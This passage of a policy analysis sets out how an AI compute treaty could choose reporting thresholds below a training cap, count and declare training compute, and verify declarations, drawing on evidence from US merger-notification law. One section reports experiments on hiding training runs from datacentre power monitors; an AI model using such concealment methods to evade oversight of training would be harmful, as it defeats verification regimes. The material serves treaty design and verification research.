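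Drafters have to convert this limit from chips into FLOP to use it. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so satellites may miss the facility behind any smaller run. For a cap of 10^27 FLOP, as in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal, a reporting threshold of 10^26 would be above this level and a threshold of 10^25 would be below it. For MIRI's cap of 10^24, satellite detection is no reason to choose one ratio between threshold and cap over another, because satellites can miss even runs above the cap.

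Under a low cap, therefore, enforcement has to rely on chip records and monitoring inside data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 100 days. A reporting threshold near that figure, with R at about 20, would fit the chip rule well. If the threshold were lower, declaration of the smaller runs would depend mostly on developers' honesty. The duty to declare them can still be useful, because failing to do so would be an offence that a whistleblower could reveal, but nobody should assume the register is complete.

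### Ratios in other regimes

| Regime | Quantities compared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Cap and close-in measurement (150 and 50 kilotons) | 3 |
| Nuclear tests | Cap and on-site inspection (150 and 35 kilotons) | 4.3 |
| Chemical weapons, Schedule 3 | Inspection and declaration (200 and 30 tonnes) | 6.7 |
| Chemical weapons, Schedule 2 | Inspection and declaration (10 tonnes and 1 tonne for Part B) | 10 |
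| Three AI drafts | Cap and licence or approval | 100 |

The nuclear ratio of 3 matches what the formula gives for an uncertainty factor of two and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. There is no sign that the negotiators calculated it that way, but the ratio suited nuclear testing because nobody can combine ten 30-kiloton tests into a 300-kiloton explosion, and seismic stations around the world record any explosion near the cap. Developers can build up a large training run from smaller ones, and no comparable network detects runs near the cap, so a compute treaty needs a wider gap.

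The chemical ratios compare the thresholds for two duties, with no prohibited quantity above them, so they are a better guide to the gap between two lower tiers than to the gap below a cap. Under Schedule 1, the ceiling for a whole state is 10,000 times the amount at which a single laboratory must declare its production. Such a wide gap makes sense because many laboratories share the ceiling. A treaty that capped a state's total training compute would need a similarly wide gap between the national cap and the reporting threshold for each run.

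### A worked choice for a cap of 10^24 FLOP

Suppose negotiators have agreed on a cap of 10^24 FLOP, declarations that need no approval, and a yearly review of the numbers. They want the reporting threshold to catch both runs that end at the cap and runs that, by the end of the year, use less compute to match the capability that training at the cap produces today.

If the compute needed falls tenfold in the year, the second kind of run will take 10^23 FLOP just before the review, and an honest forecast could be a third of that. The gap ratio should therefore be at least 30, which is the threefold forecasting error multiplied by the tenfold fall in compute between reviews. A reporting threshold of 3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a ratio of about 33, which also exceeds the 12.6 needed for a foreign government that estimates compute from test scores. A cap-level run would cross this threshold with 97%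 of its compute still to come, and a developer would have to split such a run into at least 34 parts to avoid reporting. The threshold is slightly below what an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do in 100 days.

On the earlier estimates, this threshold would produce roughly 700 to 1,700 filings a year. Checking them at two days each would take 1,400 to 3,400 working days.

Two tiers below the cap could cover more runs with less work than a single tier. Developers would file a short notice for runs above 10^22 FLOP, giving little more than their name, the location, the dates and the expected total. Above 10^23 FLOP, they would make a full declaration and be open to routine inspection. If an official can process a short notice in an hour, 800 to 2,000 notices would take 100 to 250 working days, and 400 to 1,000 full declarations would take 800 to 2,000 days. The total is about a third less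 than under the single tier, even though the reporting threshold is three times lower.

A second tier saves staff time only if there are many small runs and a notice takes much less time to process than a declaration. If the authority gradually adds questions to the notice until it resembles a declaration, the second tier saves no time and adds another threshold to argue about. A small caseload also gives little reason for two tiers. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP and a reporting threshold of 10^25, even 200 full declarations a year would take only 400 working days to process, so the authority could require one for every reportable run.

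For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a gap ratio of 100 is reasonable if the lowest tier requires only a notification. A ratio of about 30 is better if every run needs a full declaration. A ratio of 3 could work only if developers had to update their forecasts, foreign governments had better evidence than test scores, and the authority reviewed the numbers every few months.

### Revising the numbers

More frequent reviews allow a smaller ratio between the cap and the reporting threshold. With tenfold annual progress, the compute needed for a given capability falls only about 1.8-fold between quarterly reviews, so the minimum ratio drops from 30 to a little over 5. But developers would find quarterly changes hard to follow, and members would have to agree to each one.

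An outdated threshold can easily stay in force. The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models seemed likely to cross the threshold within months. A treaty could avoid this by automatically moving its thresholds each year by a measured rate, unless the members agreed otherwise.

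Treaty drafters who borrow from the debate over the EU threshold may need to move their own thresholds in the opposite direction. Most people who want to revise the EU threshold want to raise it, so that it keeps covering only the largest models. Kumar and Manning show that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in their median forecast. A treaty that tries to keep a particular capability out of reach has to lower its thresholds, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues. The number of models covered also wouldn't stay steady under a cap, because the largest lawful run would stop growing while more and more developers became able to afford one.

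Declarations would provide much of the evidence for each review. Epoch AI blames the uncertainty about algorithmic progress mainly on a shortage of good data, because developers often do not publish their training compute. An authority that held the compute figure for every run in the band, and tested a sample of the finished models, could measure progress below the cap far better than anyone can now. It could also compare forecasts with final totals and replace the assumed uncertainty factor with a measured one. But it should be slow to narrow the gap on that basis, because even after 300 runs in a row without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, ten times the rate the stricter standard allows.

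If the authority keeps lowering the cap and the reporting threshold together, the threshold will eventually cover ordinary computing. To hold capability constant under tenfold annual progress, the authority would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within two years. With the ratio still at about 33, the reporting threshold would then be 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation reaches in nine days. With threefold annual progress, the threshold would fall to this level after a little over four years.

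*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found a related problem with limits on the computing power used to run models. It compared harmful uses, such as disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, with legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures and transcribing customer calls. Every legitimate task it examined needed more compute than the harmful ones, so a limit low enough to stop the abuse would also have disrupted the legitimate work. Training thresholds may reach a similar point if progress continues at its recent rate. The treaty should therefore set a floor for the reporting threshold in advance and require members to agree on other controls before the threshold falls to that floor.

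## Writing the declaration and counting the compute

Whether a declaration helps in a dispute depends on what it contains. The European Commission asks for an estimate of training compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer made it. That is enough for a law that only has to establish whether a model's training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, but it would help little in the opening case. A foreign government that had estimated 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would read "0.80 × 10^24, estimated from chip-hours" and still not know why the two figures differ.

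### What to fix before the run starts

In a useful declaration, the developer commits to both the total and the inputs behind it. The most important input is the planned stopping point, which should be a number of tokens, because a plan to train until the model stops improving is not a forecast. For a model with 20 billion parameters, pre-training on 5.2 trillion tokens takes 0.62 × 10^24 FLOP, and every further trillion tokens adds 0.12 × 10^24 FLOP.

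The number format and the chips limit how much compute the run could have used. At full speed, 2,000 H100s could perform 2.7 × 10^24 operations in 16 days with 16-bit numbers, or twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The draft by Scher and colleagues would already require each state to keep a register of its larger clusters, updated every 90 days, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. A declaration could then cite a register entry instead of listing 2,000 chips.

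The developer should also name any earlier model whose parameters it reuses. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce those parameters counts toward the new total, so a model that took 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is then trained for another 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP has a total of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the first filing omits the earlier model, the later dispute will be about whether the developer hid it.

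Erben and colleagues recommend filing in stages. The developer would notify the regulator when it settles how much compute to allocate, typically three to four weeks before training, send details when training ends, and file again when the model is final. A treaty would also need updates during the run. The AI Act's two-week limit is too long for these updates, because the run in the opening case adds 0.05 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or 0.7 × 10^24 in two weeks. A one-day deadline is more realistic.

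### Which operations count

The total also depends on the counting rules. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting all the compute a developer uses in developing the final system, because developers can exploit narrower rules. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters.

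| Item | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training by the same developer | Adds to the total | Adds to the total | Separate run with its own limit |
| Generating private synthetic data | Adds to the total | Adds to the total | Apparently outside the definition |
| Work lost in a failed run | No clear rule | Adds to the total | No clear rule |
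| Training the teacher model in distillation | Left out | Adds to the total, unless the teacher was already open | Separate run |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Left out | Adds to the total | No explicit rule |
| Number format | All operations count equally | No specific rule | Actual operations or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |

Whether a project exceeds the cap can depend on how post-training compute is counted. If a developer uses 0.95 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 0.09 × 10^24 for post-training, the total is 1.04 × 10^24, which exceeds a cap of 10^24 on the sum. Under the MIRI draft, the same project consists of two lawful runs, because pre-training is below 10^24 and post-training is below its separate limit of 10^23.

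When a developer trains on synthetic data, meaning material that another model writes, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including the compute for discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 40 billion parameters that writes 2 trillion tokens uses 0.16 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to a pre-training run of 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the best tenth counted, the total would be about 0.92 × 10^24 FLOP.

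The Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. A developer near the cap could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it had generated. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest counting any that the developer released in, for example, the six months before it began work on the model. That would close most of the loophole, although Erben and colleagues warn that auditors struggle to find synthetic text in a dataset, let alone identify which model generated it.

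Routine hardware failures have little effect on the count. Chips failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Discarded training matters more. If a developer plans a run of 0.85 × 10^24 FLOP but discards 0.2 × 10^24 of training and resumes from an earlier saved copy, its chips perform 1.05 × 10^24 operations. There is a good reason to leave the discarded part out of the count, since it adds nothing to the final model, but a developer could also describe a second, successful model as a failure. To guard against this, a treaty could require developers to count discarded training unless they report the failure within a day and keep the abandoned copy for inspectors.

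The rules differ most on distillation. Suppose a teacher model takes 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a student that imitates it takes 0.3 × 10^24. The Commission would count 0.3 × 10^24 for the student, plus the compute used to generate any private data with the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^24. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million omits the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, although V3 learned partly from R1's outputs. They supported the Commission's draft guidelines for counting teacher models, but the final version leaves them out.

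Counting the teacher's training compute fits the purpose of a cap better, since the student inherits capabilities that took the larger amount of compute to produce. But because R1 was built on V3, a carelessly written rule would count V3's pre-training twice. Any private model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the treaty would also become unusable as a teacher, while an equally capable open model would remain exempt. Negotiators may want that result for private models, but they should choose it deliberately.

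The way a rule treats number formats can halve or double a count. If a rule converted all operations to 16-bit equivalents, a run of 1.6 × 10^24 8-bit operations would count as 0.8 × 10^24, and developers would have a strong reason to switch to smaller formats. The Commission and the MIRI draft both avoid this. They differ on larger formats, because the draft uses the unconverted count or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 0.6 × 10^24 32-bit operations counts as 0.6 × 10^24 for the Commission. It counts as 1.2 × 10^24 under the draft if the 16-bit equivalent is proportional to the number of bits, as in the draft's measure of chip capacity.

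Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that counting its compute does not discourage it. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training often improves capabilities too. Erben and colleagues' approach is safer near a cap. The Commission's narrower exemption for tests that do not improve the model protects safety evaluations without requiring anyone to decide what a fine-tuning dataset was for.

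No treaty will foresee every case, so the form of the declaration matters as much as the rules. Casper and colleagues recommend an itemised report that describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every estimate and exemption. Such a report lets the parties recalculate the total if they later agree on a different rule. The developer should also list the operations it leaves out of the total, because chip logs and outside estimates will include them.

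### How much error to accept

Developers who rely on the Commission's 30% margin must document their assumptions. Casper and colleagues leave the margin to regulators, and the MIRI draft calls for an estimate without specifying a margin. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a 30% margin is too wide for any declared total above 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP, because the upper end of the range would exceed the cap.

A treaty could turn this into a rule by requiring the upper end of the declared range, at 95% confidence, to stay below the cap. A developer whose actual compute could exceed its estimate by 30% would then have to plan for no more than 0.77 × 10^24 FLOP, while one whose compute could exceed its estimate by only 10% could plan for 0.91 × 10^24. Developers who measured more carefully could therefore plan larger runs, though some would claim more precision than they have. The authority could check for this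 by comparing developers' earlier forecasts with their final totals.

Final totals should have at least three significant figures. Rounding to two would turn 1.04 × 10^24, which is over the cap, into 1.0 × 10^24, which is exactly the cap.

### Code, data and trade secrets

The MIRI draft requires both an estimate and access to all the training code and data before a run starts. The treaty's technical body may ask for more documents, and it may refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during training, and the developer must report each one.

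MIRI wants this access mainly so that inspectors can check for forbidden training methods. Measuring compute requires far less access, since the basic formula needs only the number of parameters and tokens. Even with full access, staff could search and sample the data but not read all of it, because the 5.2 trillion tokens in the earlier example would fill about 20 terabytes.

Developers have good reasons to resist disclosure. Their code and choice of data are among their most valuable secrets, and the data may include medical or banking records. An authority with access to many developers' methods would be an obvious target for spies. Under the MIRI draft, the authority would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China, where the leading competitors are based.

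The draft would have staff examine code and data under supervision, either at the training site or through an approved secure system that logs their access. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. Sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, though MIRI acknowledges that other states may find this unfair. These measures make copying harder, but an expert who has read about a new training method can still remember it. The Commission has a legal duty to keep what it learns confidential, which helps prevent leaks by officials but not theft.

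A notification-only band could require less information at the start. Erben and colleagues note that developers usually consider hardware figures less sensitive than a model's design or the size of its dataset. Other governments could therefore receive the chip-hours, number format and utilisation, while only the inspectorate would see the parameter and token counts.

The developer could submit a cryptographic hash of each code and data file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Altering the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If a dispute arose, inspectors could examine the files on site and compare them with the hashes to confirm that the developer had not replaced them since the declaration. Inspectors would need other checks to establish that the developer had trained on those files, because the hashes would not prove it.

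### Checking a declared total

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates, one from the model and one from the hardware, so that a regulator can compare them. This works only if the utilisation figure comes from a separate measurement. Developers commonly calculate it from the speed at which the model processes tokens:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (chips × peak speed × time).

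If a developer puts that figure into the hardware formula, the chips, speed and time cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two estimates will then agree exactly, even if the token count is false.

Cloud providers' records are a more independent check. Providers already log chip-hours and chip types for billing, and Ansari rates this method as usable now. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single run. For example, a customer that rented 500 H100s for 16 days could not have exceeded 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the limit would be 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the provider would also have to know the number format. Billing records also miss developers that own their chips and customers that use several providers.

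A cluster of 2,000 chips can do far more computation than the cap allows, so inspectors need to know how heavily the chips were used. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting averages for the whole cluster rather than logs for every chip, because something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They also warn that current chips cannot report utilisation separately for two programs running at once.

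The H100 has internal counters that record its operations. According to Ansari, engineers designed them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In 2026, therefore, chip logs are good evidence only when the developer is honest.

Power meters do not depend on the developer's software. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published figures based on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so a building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute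 recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without such a run.

They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the work done at each step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small experiments, this variation also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93% to 267%. At those rates, hiding the equivalent of a 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP run would take 1.5 to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

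The results are promising for checking a claim that a data centre is only serving users, but nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements from a real facility. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector. The method detects training but does not measure how much compute it uses. Inspectors might be able to count the training steps from the rhythm and multiply by the declared number of tokens per step, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

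Partial re-running comes closest to checking the total itself. The developer saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors choose a stretch between two copies, repeat it with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the second copy. They can also count the operations while doing so. Re-running 1% of the opening case would take the same 2,000 chips just under four hours. If a developer had falsified a tenth of a run, checking 20 stretches at random would give inspectors an 88% chance of finding at least one false stretch.

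The MIRI draft lists re-running as an option, but apparently no one has published a trial of it on a large training run. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which produces small rounding differences, so inspectors would have to decide how closely the results must match. They would also have to compare the last saved copy with the model the developer releases, because the developer could otherwise train the model further after saving that copy and leave the extra training out of the declaration.

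### A sample declaration

The example below assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a treaty that counts lost work but not repeated calculations. The developer expects repeated calculations to add 0.29 × 10^24 operations, using the ratio reported in *Deep Ignorance*. Its chips should therefore perform about 1.1 × 10^24 operations in total, matching the foreign government's estimate in the opening case. If the developer declares this before the run, the government can ask inspectors to check the claim instead of treating it as an excuse.

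The main trigger for an update is a forecast above 0.88 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% over the original. With the same relative margin of error, the upper end of the range would be 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the run had already reached 0.88 × 10^24 FLOP when the developer noticed, it would take more than two additional days to reach the cap.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filing | Full declaration, 21 December 2026 |
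| Developer and site | Developer A; data centre B, cluster 14 in the chip register |
| Dates | 11 to 27 January 2027 |
| Forecast total | 0.80 × 10^24 FLOP; 95% range 0.71 to 0.90 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training | 6 × 20 billion parameters × 5.2 trillion tokens = 0.62 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | 0.08 × 10^24, including the model's attempts at tasks |
| Synthetic data | 0.06 × 10^24; a model with 30 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 200 billion |
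| Allowance for lost work | 0.04 × 10^24 |
| Operations outside the total | 0.29 × 10^24 in repeated calculations |
| Number format | 16-bit throughout |
| Chips | 2,000 H100s for 768,000 chip-hours |
| Expected utilisation | 29% for operations that count; 40% for all operations |
| Earlier models | No reused parameters; the model that writes the synthetic data is open and comes from another developer |
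| Stopping point | 5.2 trillion pre-training tokens, then the post-training listed above |
| Records | Hashes of code and data attached; a saved copy of the model every six hours |
| Update due within 24 hours if | The forecast total passes 0.88 × 10^24 FLOP; lost work passes 0.04 × 10^24; or the developer changes the chips, site, number format, stopping point or earlier models |
| Final report | Actual figures for every field by 10 February 2027 |

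## What happened to mergers below the filing threshold

The sample declaration gives an authority the details of a training run three weeks before it starts. American merger law offers evidence on what happens without such notice. Companies must notify the government before large mergers but not small ones, although the ban on harmful mergers covers both. Economists have therefore been able to compare how well the government enforced the same ban with and without notice.

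### How a merger filing works

Before the 1970s reform, competitors sometimes merged in secret. Once they had mixed their staff, factories and records, a court could hardly separate them again. Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and that the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

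The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals and wait before completing them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice run the system. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the minimum value of a reportable deal at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026, up from $126.4 million in 2025. The FTC adjusts this figure every year in line with gross national product.

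A deal above the filing threshold but worth $535.5 million or less requires a filing only if the companies are large enough. Generally, one side must have at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. For example, if a company with annual sales of $300 million agrees to pay $150 million for a chain of clinics with $40 million in assets, both companies must file, and the fee is $35,000. The fee for the largest deals is $2.46 million.

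The companies then wait 30 days while one of the agencies reviews the filing. According to the FTC, the agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or ask for more documents. If it asks for more, the companies must supply them and, in most cases, wait another 30 days before completing the deal. An agency that objects to the merger has to negotiate changes, such as the sale of some clinics, or ask a court to stop the deal, because it cannot forbid the merger itself. If it does neither, the companies may merge. The system is therefore stricter than a declaration, which does not delay a training run, but looser than prior approval.

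A company that fails to file risks a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, and a court may also order it to comply, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Filing 100 days late could thus cost $5.3 million, about 4% of the value of the smallest reportable deal. The number of reported deals is modest for an economy of this size. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, counts 260 in November 2026, up from 227 a year earlier.

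### Reportable and lawful are different questions

If the clinics in the example cost $120 million, the companies could complete the deal the same day without notifying the agencies. The deal could still be illegal, because the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits any merger that may substantially lessen competition, whatever its size. The agencies may challenge an unreported merger before or after it takes place.

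Filing does not make a merger lawful either. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, an agency that takes no action on a filing can still challenge the merger later. A compute treaty should include a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could argue that the authority accepted its figure of 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP by not objecting to the declaration.

The agencies can challenge only the mergers they find out about, so the filing threshold can affect which mergers survive, even though under the law it should not. Senator Philip Hart, one of the Act's sponsors, complained in 1975 that officials depended on the newspapers, and "if the Wall Street Journal missed one", they might miss it too. *Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2026) says that many harmful mergers still come to light only after completion, when they are hard to fix.

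### The higher threshold of 2001

Supporters of the 1976 Act expected about 150 filings a year. By 2000 the agencies were examining most American mergers, according to Howell's *Why premerger review needed reform, and still does*. One reason was that the original $15 million filing threshold had never risen with inflation. Congress raised it to $50 million from February 2001 and dropped a rule that had required filings for some smaller deals because of the percentage of shares involved.

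This sudden change created a natural experiment. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compares newly exempt deals with larger deals that companies still had to report, using a sample of more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. Notifications of the newly exempt deals dropped immediately, and investigations of them fell to almost zero. The agencies kept investigating the larger deals much as before.

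Wollmann then asked whether companies had changed their behaviour. A change in the number of small mergers after 2001 could also reflect changes in the economy, so he subtracted the trend in larger mergers to remove influences that affected all deals. He then compared mergers within an industry with mergers across industries to remove influences that affected all small deals, such as the saving on paperwork. This left an increase of 324 mergers a year between competitors, about a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the sample.

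The companies bought in these extra mergers were small. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) estimates that they accounted for $53 billion of output over ten years. The increase in mergers barely changes if the calculation leaves out deals above $150 million or the software industry, which had many small mergers. The count of investigations into unreported deals is rougher, since Wollmann doubled the Justice Department's figure because the FTC's was not available. There were so few of these investigations that even a large error would not alter the conclusion.

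The study suggests that requiring advance notice deters mergers as well as exposing them. Companies that no longer had to file were more willing to buy their competitors. If a treaty authority raised its reporting threshold, it might likewise receive fewer declarations and also see some developers start training runs that they would not have risked declaring.

### More mergers do not prove more harm

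Stapp accepted that the higher threshold had led to more mergers but denied that this showed harm to competition. The study classed two companies as competitors if they belonged to the same industry in a government classification, and many of these industries are far wider than a real market. A bakery in Maine and one in Arizona, for example, would count as competitors even if no customer could choose between them. Stapp cited a review of 80 criminal price-fixing cases. In 52 of them, the official industry was at least 100 times as large as the market the cartel seemed to affect.

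Some of the new mergers may also have been beneficial. Companies may have avoided harmless deals before 2001 because they feared an agency would mistakenly challenge them. Wollmann's comparison across industries cannot rule this out, because that fear would mostly have deterred mergers between companies that looked like competitors. The agencies blocked an average of 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year after it, but these numbers are too small to show whether enforcement had weakened.

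Wollmann had already conceded that the findings did not show whether the old threshold was better. Exemptions save companies money and let officials concentrate on other cases. To answer Stapp, a study had to examine real local markets and measure harm directly.

### The dialysis study

Dialysis clinics filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients typically need three sessions a week, so they choose a clinic near home, and two clinics in the same town compete directly. The government's Medicare insurance programme largely sets the price, so clinics compete on quality. If the owner of one clinic buys the other, it has less reason to provide good care.

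Most clinics are worth about $4 million, so a company can buy many of them without reaching the filing threshold. *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann, 2020) gives an example with a $75 million threshold. A chain of 18 clinics, worth $72 million, can be sold without a filing, but the buyer of a 20-clinic chain must report the purchase of all 20.

The study followed more than 4,300 clinic acquisitions between 1996 and 2017, about half of which were exempt. It calculated how much each one would increase concentration in the local market. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. Merging two of ten equal companies adds 200 points, while merging two of three equal companies adds about 2,200.

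The FTC handles harmful dialysis mergers by making the companies sell clinics in the affected towns, and it required about 270 such sales over the period. The table compares the two groups, using figures from Wollmann's 2026 summary of the study.

| | Reportable acquisitions | Exempt acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Forced sales when the local market would become highly concentrated | Up to almost 90% | Close to zero, even for local monopolies |
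| Patient survival after a large rise in concentration | No sign of harm | Down 2 percentage points, from 86% |
| Patients going into hospital after a large rise in concentration | No sign of harm | Up 4 percentage points, from 64% |

With other factors held equal, exemption reduced the likelihood of enforcement by about 90%. The average clinic treated 39 patients, so a fall of two percentage points in annual survival means about three more deaths per clinic every four years. Health outcomes had been stable before these acquisitions, which makes it less likely that buyers had chosen clinics that were already getting worse.

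Wollmann also estimated the effect of requiring companies to report every dialysis merger. The benefits came to about $2.1 billion, mostly because companies would not have attempted many of the harmful mergers, and the government would have spent an extra $10 million. These figures depend on the value placed on a year of life and exclude what companies would have spent on filing. But roughly 2,000 clinics changed hands without a filing, so companies would have had to spend an average of about $1 million per clinic to cancel the benefit. A short form for small deals, which Wollmann recommends, would cost far less. It would serve much the same purpose as the short notice for runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP.

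The dialysis study answers Stapp for one industry, because it measures what happened to patients in markets where they really do choose between the clinics. An article on the research from Chicago Booth, the business school where Wollmann then worked, noted that it remains an open question whether small mergers do as much damage elsewhere. Dialysis patients are unusually vulnerable and cannot easily travel, so the findings may not apply to other industries.

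Evidence from other industries is less clear. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) finds that the 2001 change coincided with a shift towards mergers within industries and towards companies that made repeated acquisitions, but the pattern differed sharply between goods and services. In Germany, Weichselbaumer studied mergers between companies that bid for public contracts. Four years later, competition in the auctions had fallen more after mergers the national authority had reviewed than after those below the review threshold. The result reversed when the merging companies had previously bid in the same auctions. Review may therefore help most when officials can see from the start that the companies compete.

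### Deals that stop just short of the threshold

The studies of 2001 and of dialysis treat a deal's value as given, but companies can sometimes adjust it. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals just below the filing threshold than the usual pattern of deal values would predict.

An excess like this, called bunching, does not always mean avoidance. Buyers and sellers also like round numbers. Wollmann's data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, compared with 5 to 10 in each nearby $100,000 range. A count of deals around a $50 million threshold would include those priced at a round number as well as any priced to avoid filing.

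Kepler and colleagues could distinguish avoidance from a preference for certain prices because the threshold now changes every year, usually to a figure that isn't round, such as $133.9 million. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog article on the study, which covers deals from 2001 to 2019, they report that the excess of deals below the threshold moved with it. No excess appeared around the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply, or among hotel and property deals, which are always exempt. These checks make avoidance much the better explanation.

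Companies may have used contract terms to keep the values down. Deals just below the threshold more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the purchased business performs. The buyer has some freedom in valuing an earnout because the amount is not known in advance. Buyers also paid lower premiums for private companies in these deals. In return, sellers were more likely to receive cash instead of shares, and their chief executives were more likely to keep a job.

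Competition seems to have suffered afterwards. Profit margins and product prices rose, and so did the share prices of the buyers' competitors. Competitors should normally lose business and value if a merger only makes the buyer more efficient, but gain if it lets every company in the market charge more. The deals were also more common between companies in the same industry and state.

Wollmann saw no bunching among dialysis deals and assumed that the daily penalty discouraged it. This is compatible with the excess that Kepler and colleagues found, since dialysis is only one industry and their excess came mainly from public companies buying private ones. But about 20 sales of a single clinic by one large chain to another involved unusually large increases in market concentration, so some companies may have been buying their competitors in pieces.

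### Mergers whose size is hard to adjust

If companies choose to stay below the threshold, the deals below it may differ from those above it in other ways. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) reduced this problem by studying only purchases of publicly listed companies. A listed company has a public market price, and its shareholders vote on the merger, so the buyer and seller cannot easily agree on an artificially low value. These deals did not bunch below the threshold.

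In three comparisons, companies that had merged without a filing spent less on research and equipment and obtained fewer patents than companies that had filed. The first comparison covered mergers within $50 million of the threshold on either side, the second covered mergers within $10 million of it, and the third covered deals before and after the 2001 change.

Competitors of the merged companies also cut their research and investment, and their profits rose. Two laboratories doing the same work might explain why a merged company cut research, but not these changes at its competitors. The study therefore extends the evidence of harm beyond dialysis, though research spending and patents are less direct measures of harm than patient survival.

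The effect does not seem to come mainly from investigations. In 2020 the agencies investigated 169 of 1,637 reported mergers, and only about 8% of those within $50 million above the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa argue that a filing also draws the agencies' attention to a company's later deals. Consistent with this, unreported mergers reduced investment more when they came before a company's reported merger than after it. If the same is true of AI, one declared run could make a developer more careful about its undeclared ones, but a developer that never declares a run would not feel this pressure.

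### What carries over to training runs

Harmful mergers remained illegal, and the agencies could challenge a merger of any size, but they almost never challenged those they weren't notified of in advance. This is good evidence against relying on a compute cap with no declaration band below it. Under such a cap, a government would depend on whatever it happened to notice about a training run, probably after the developer had finished the model.

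More public information would not necessarily have solved the problem. Medicare's records listed the owners of nearly every dialysis clinic, and Wollmann used them years later to reconstruct thousands of acquisitions, but the FTC needed to hear about a particular merger while it could still act. Satellite images and chip sales records could be just as useless if nobody connected them to a training run in time. However, an intelligence agency looking for a rival's treaty violations would have more staff and a stronger motive than the FTC had for watching small clinics.

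Wollmann also found that companies filed for 99% of the dialysis acquisitions that required it. This is encouraging, but those companies faced heavy daily penalties under a single government. They also could not hide who owned a clinic that treated patients every week, whereas a data centre is easier to conceal.

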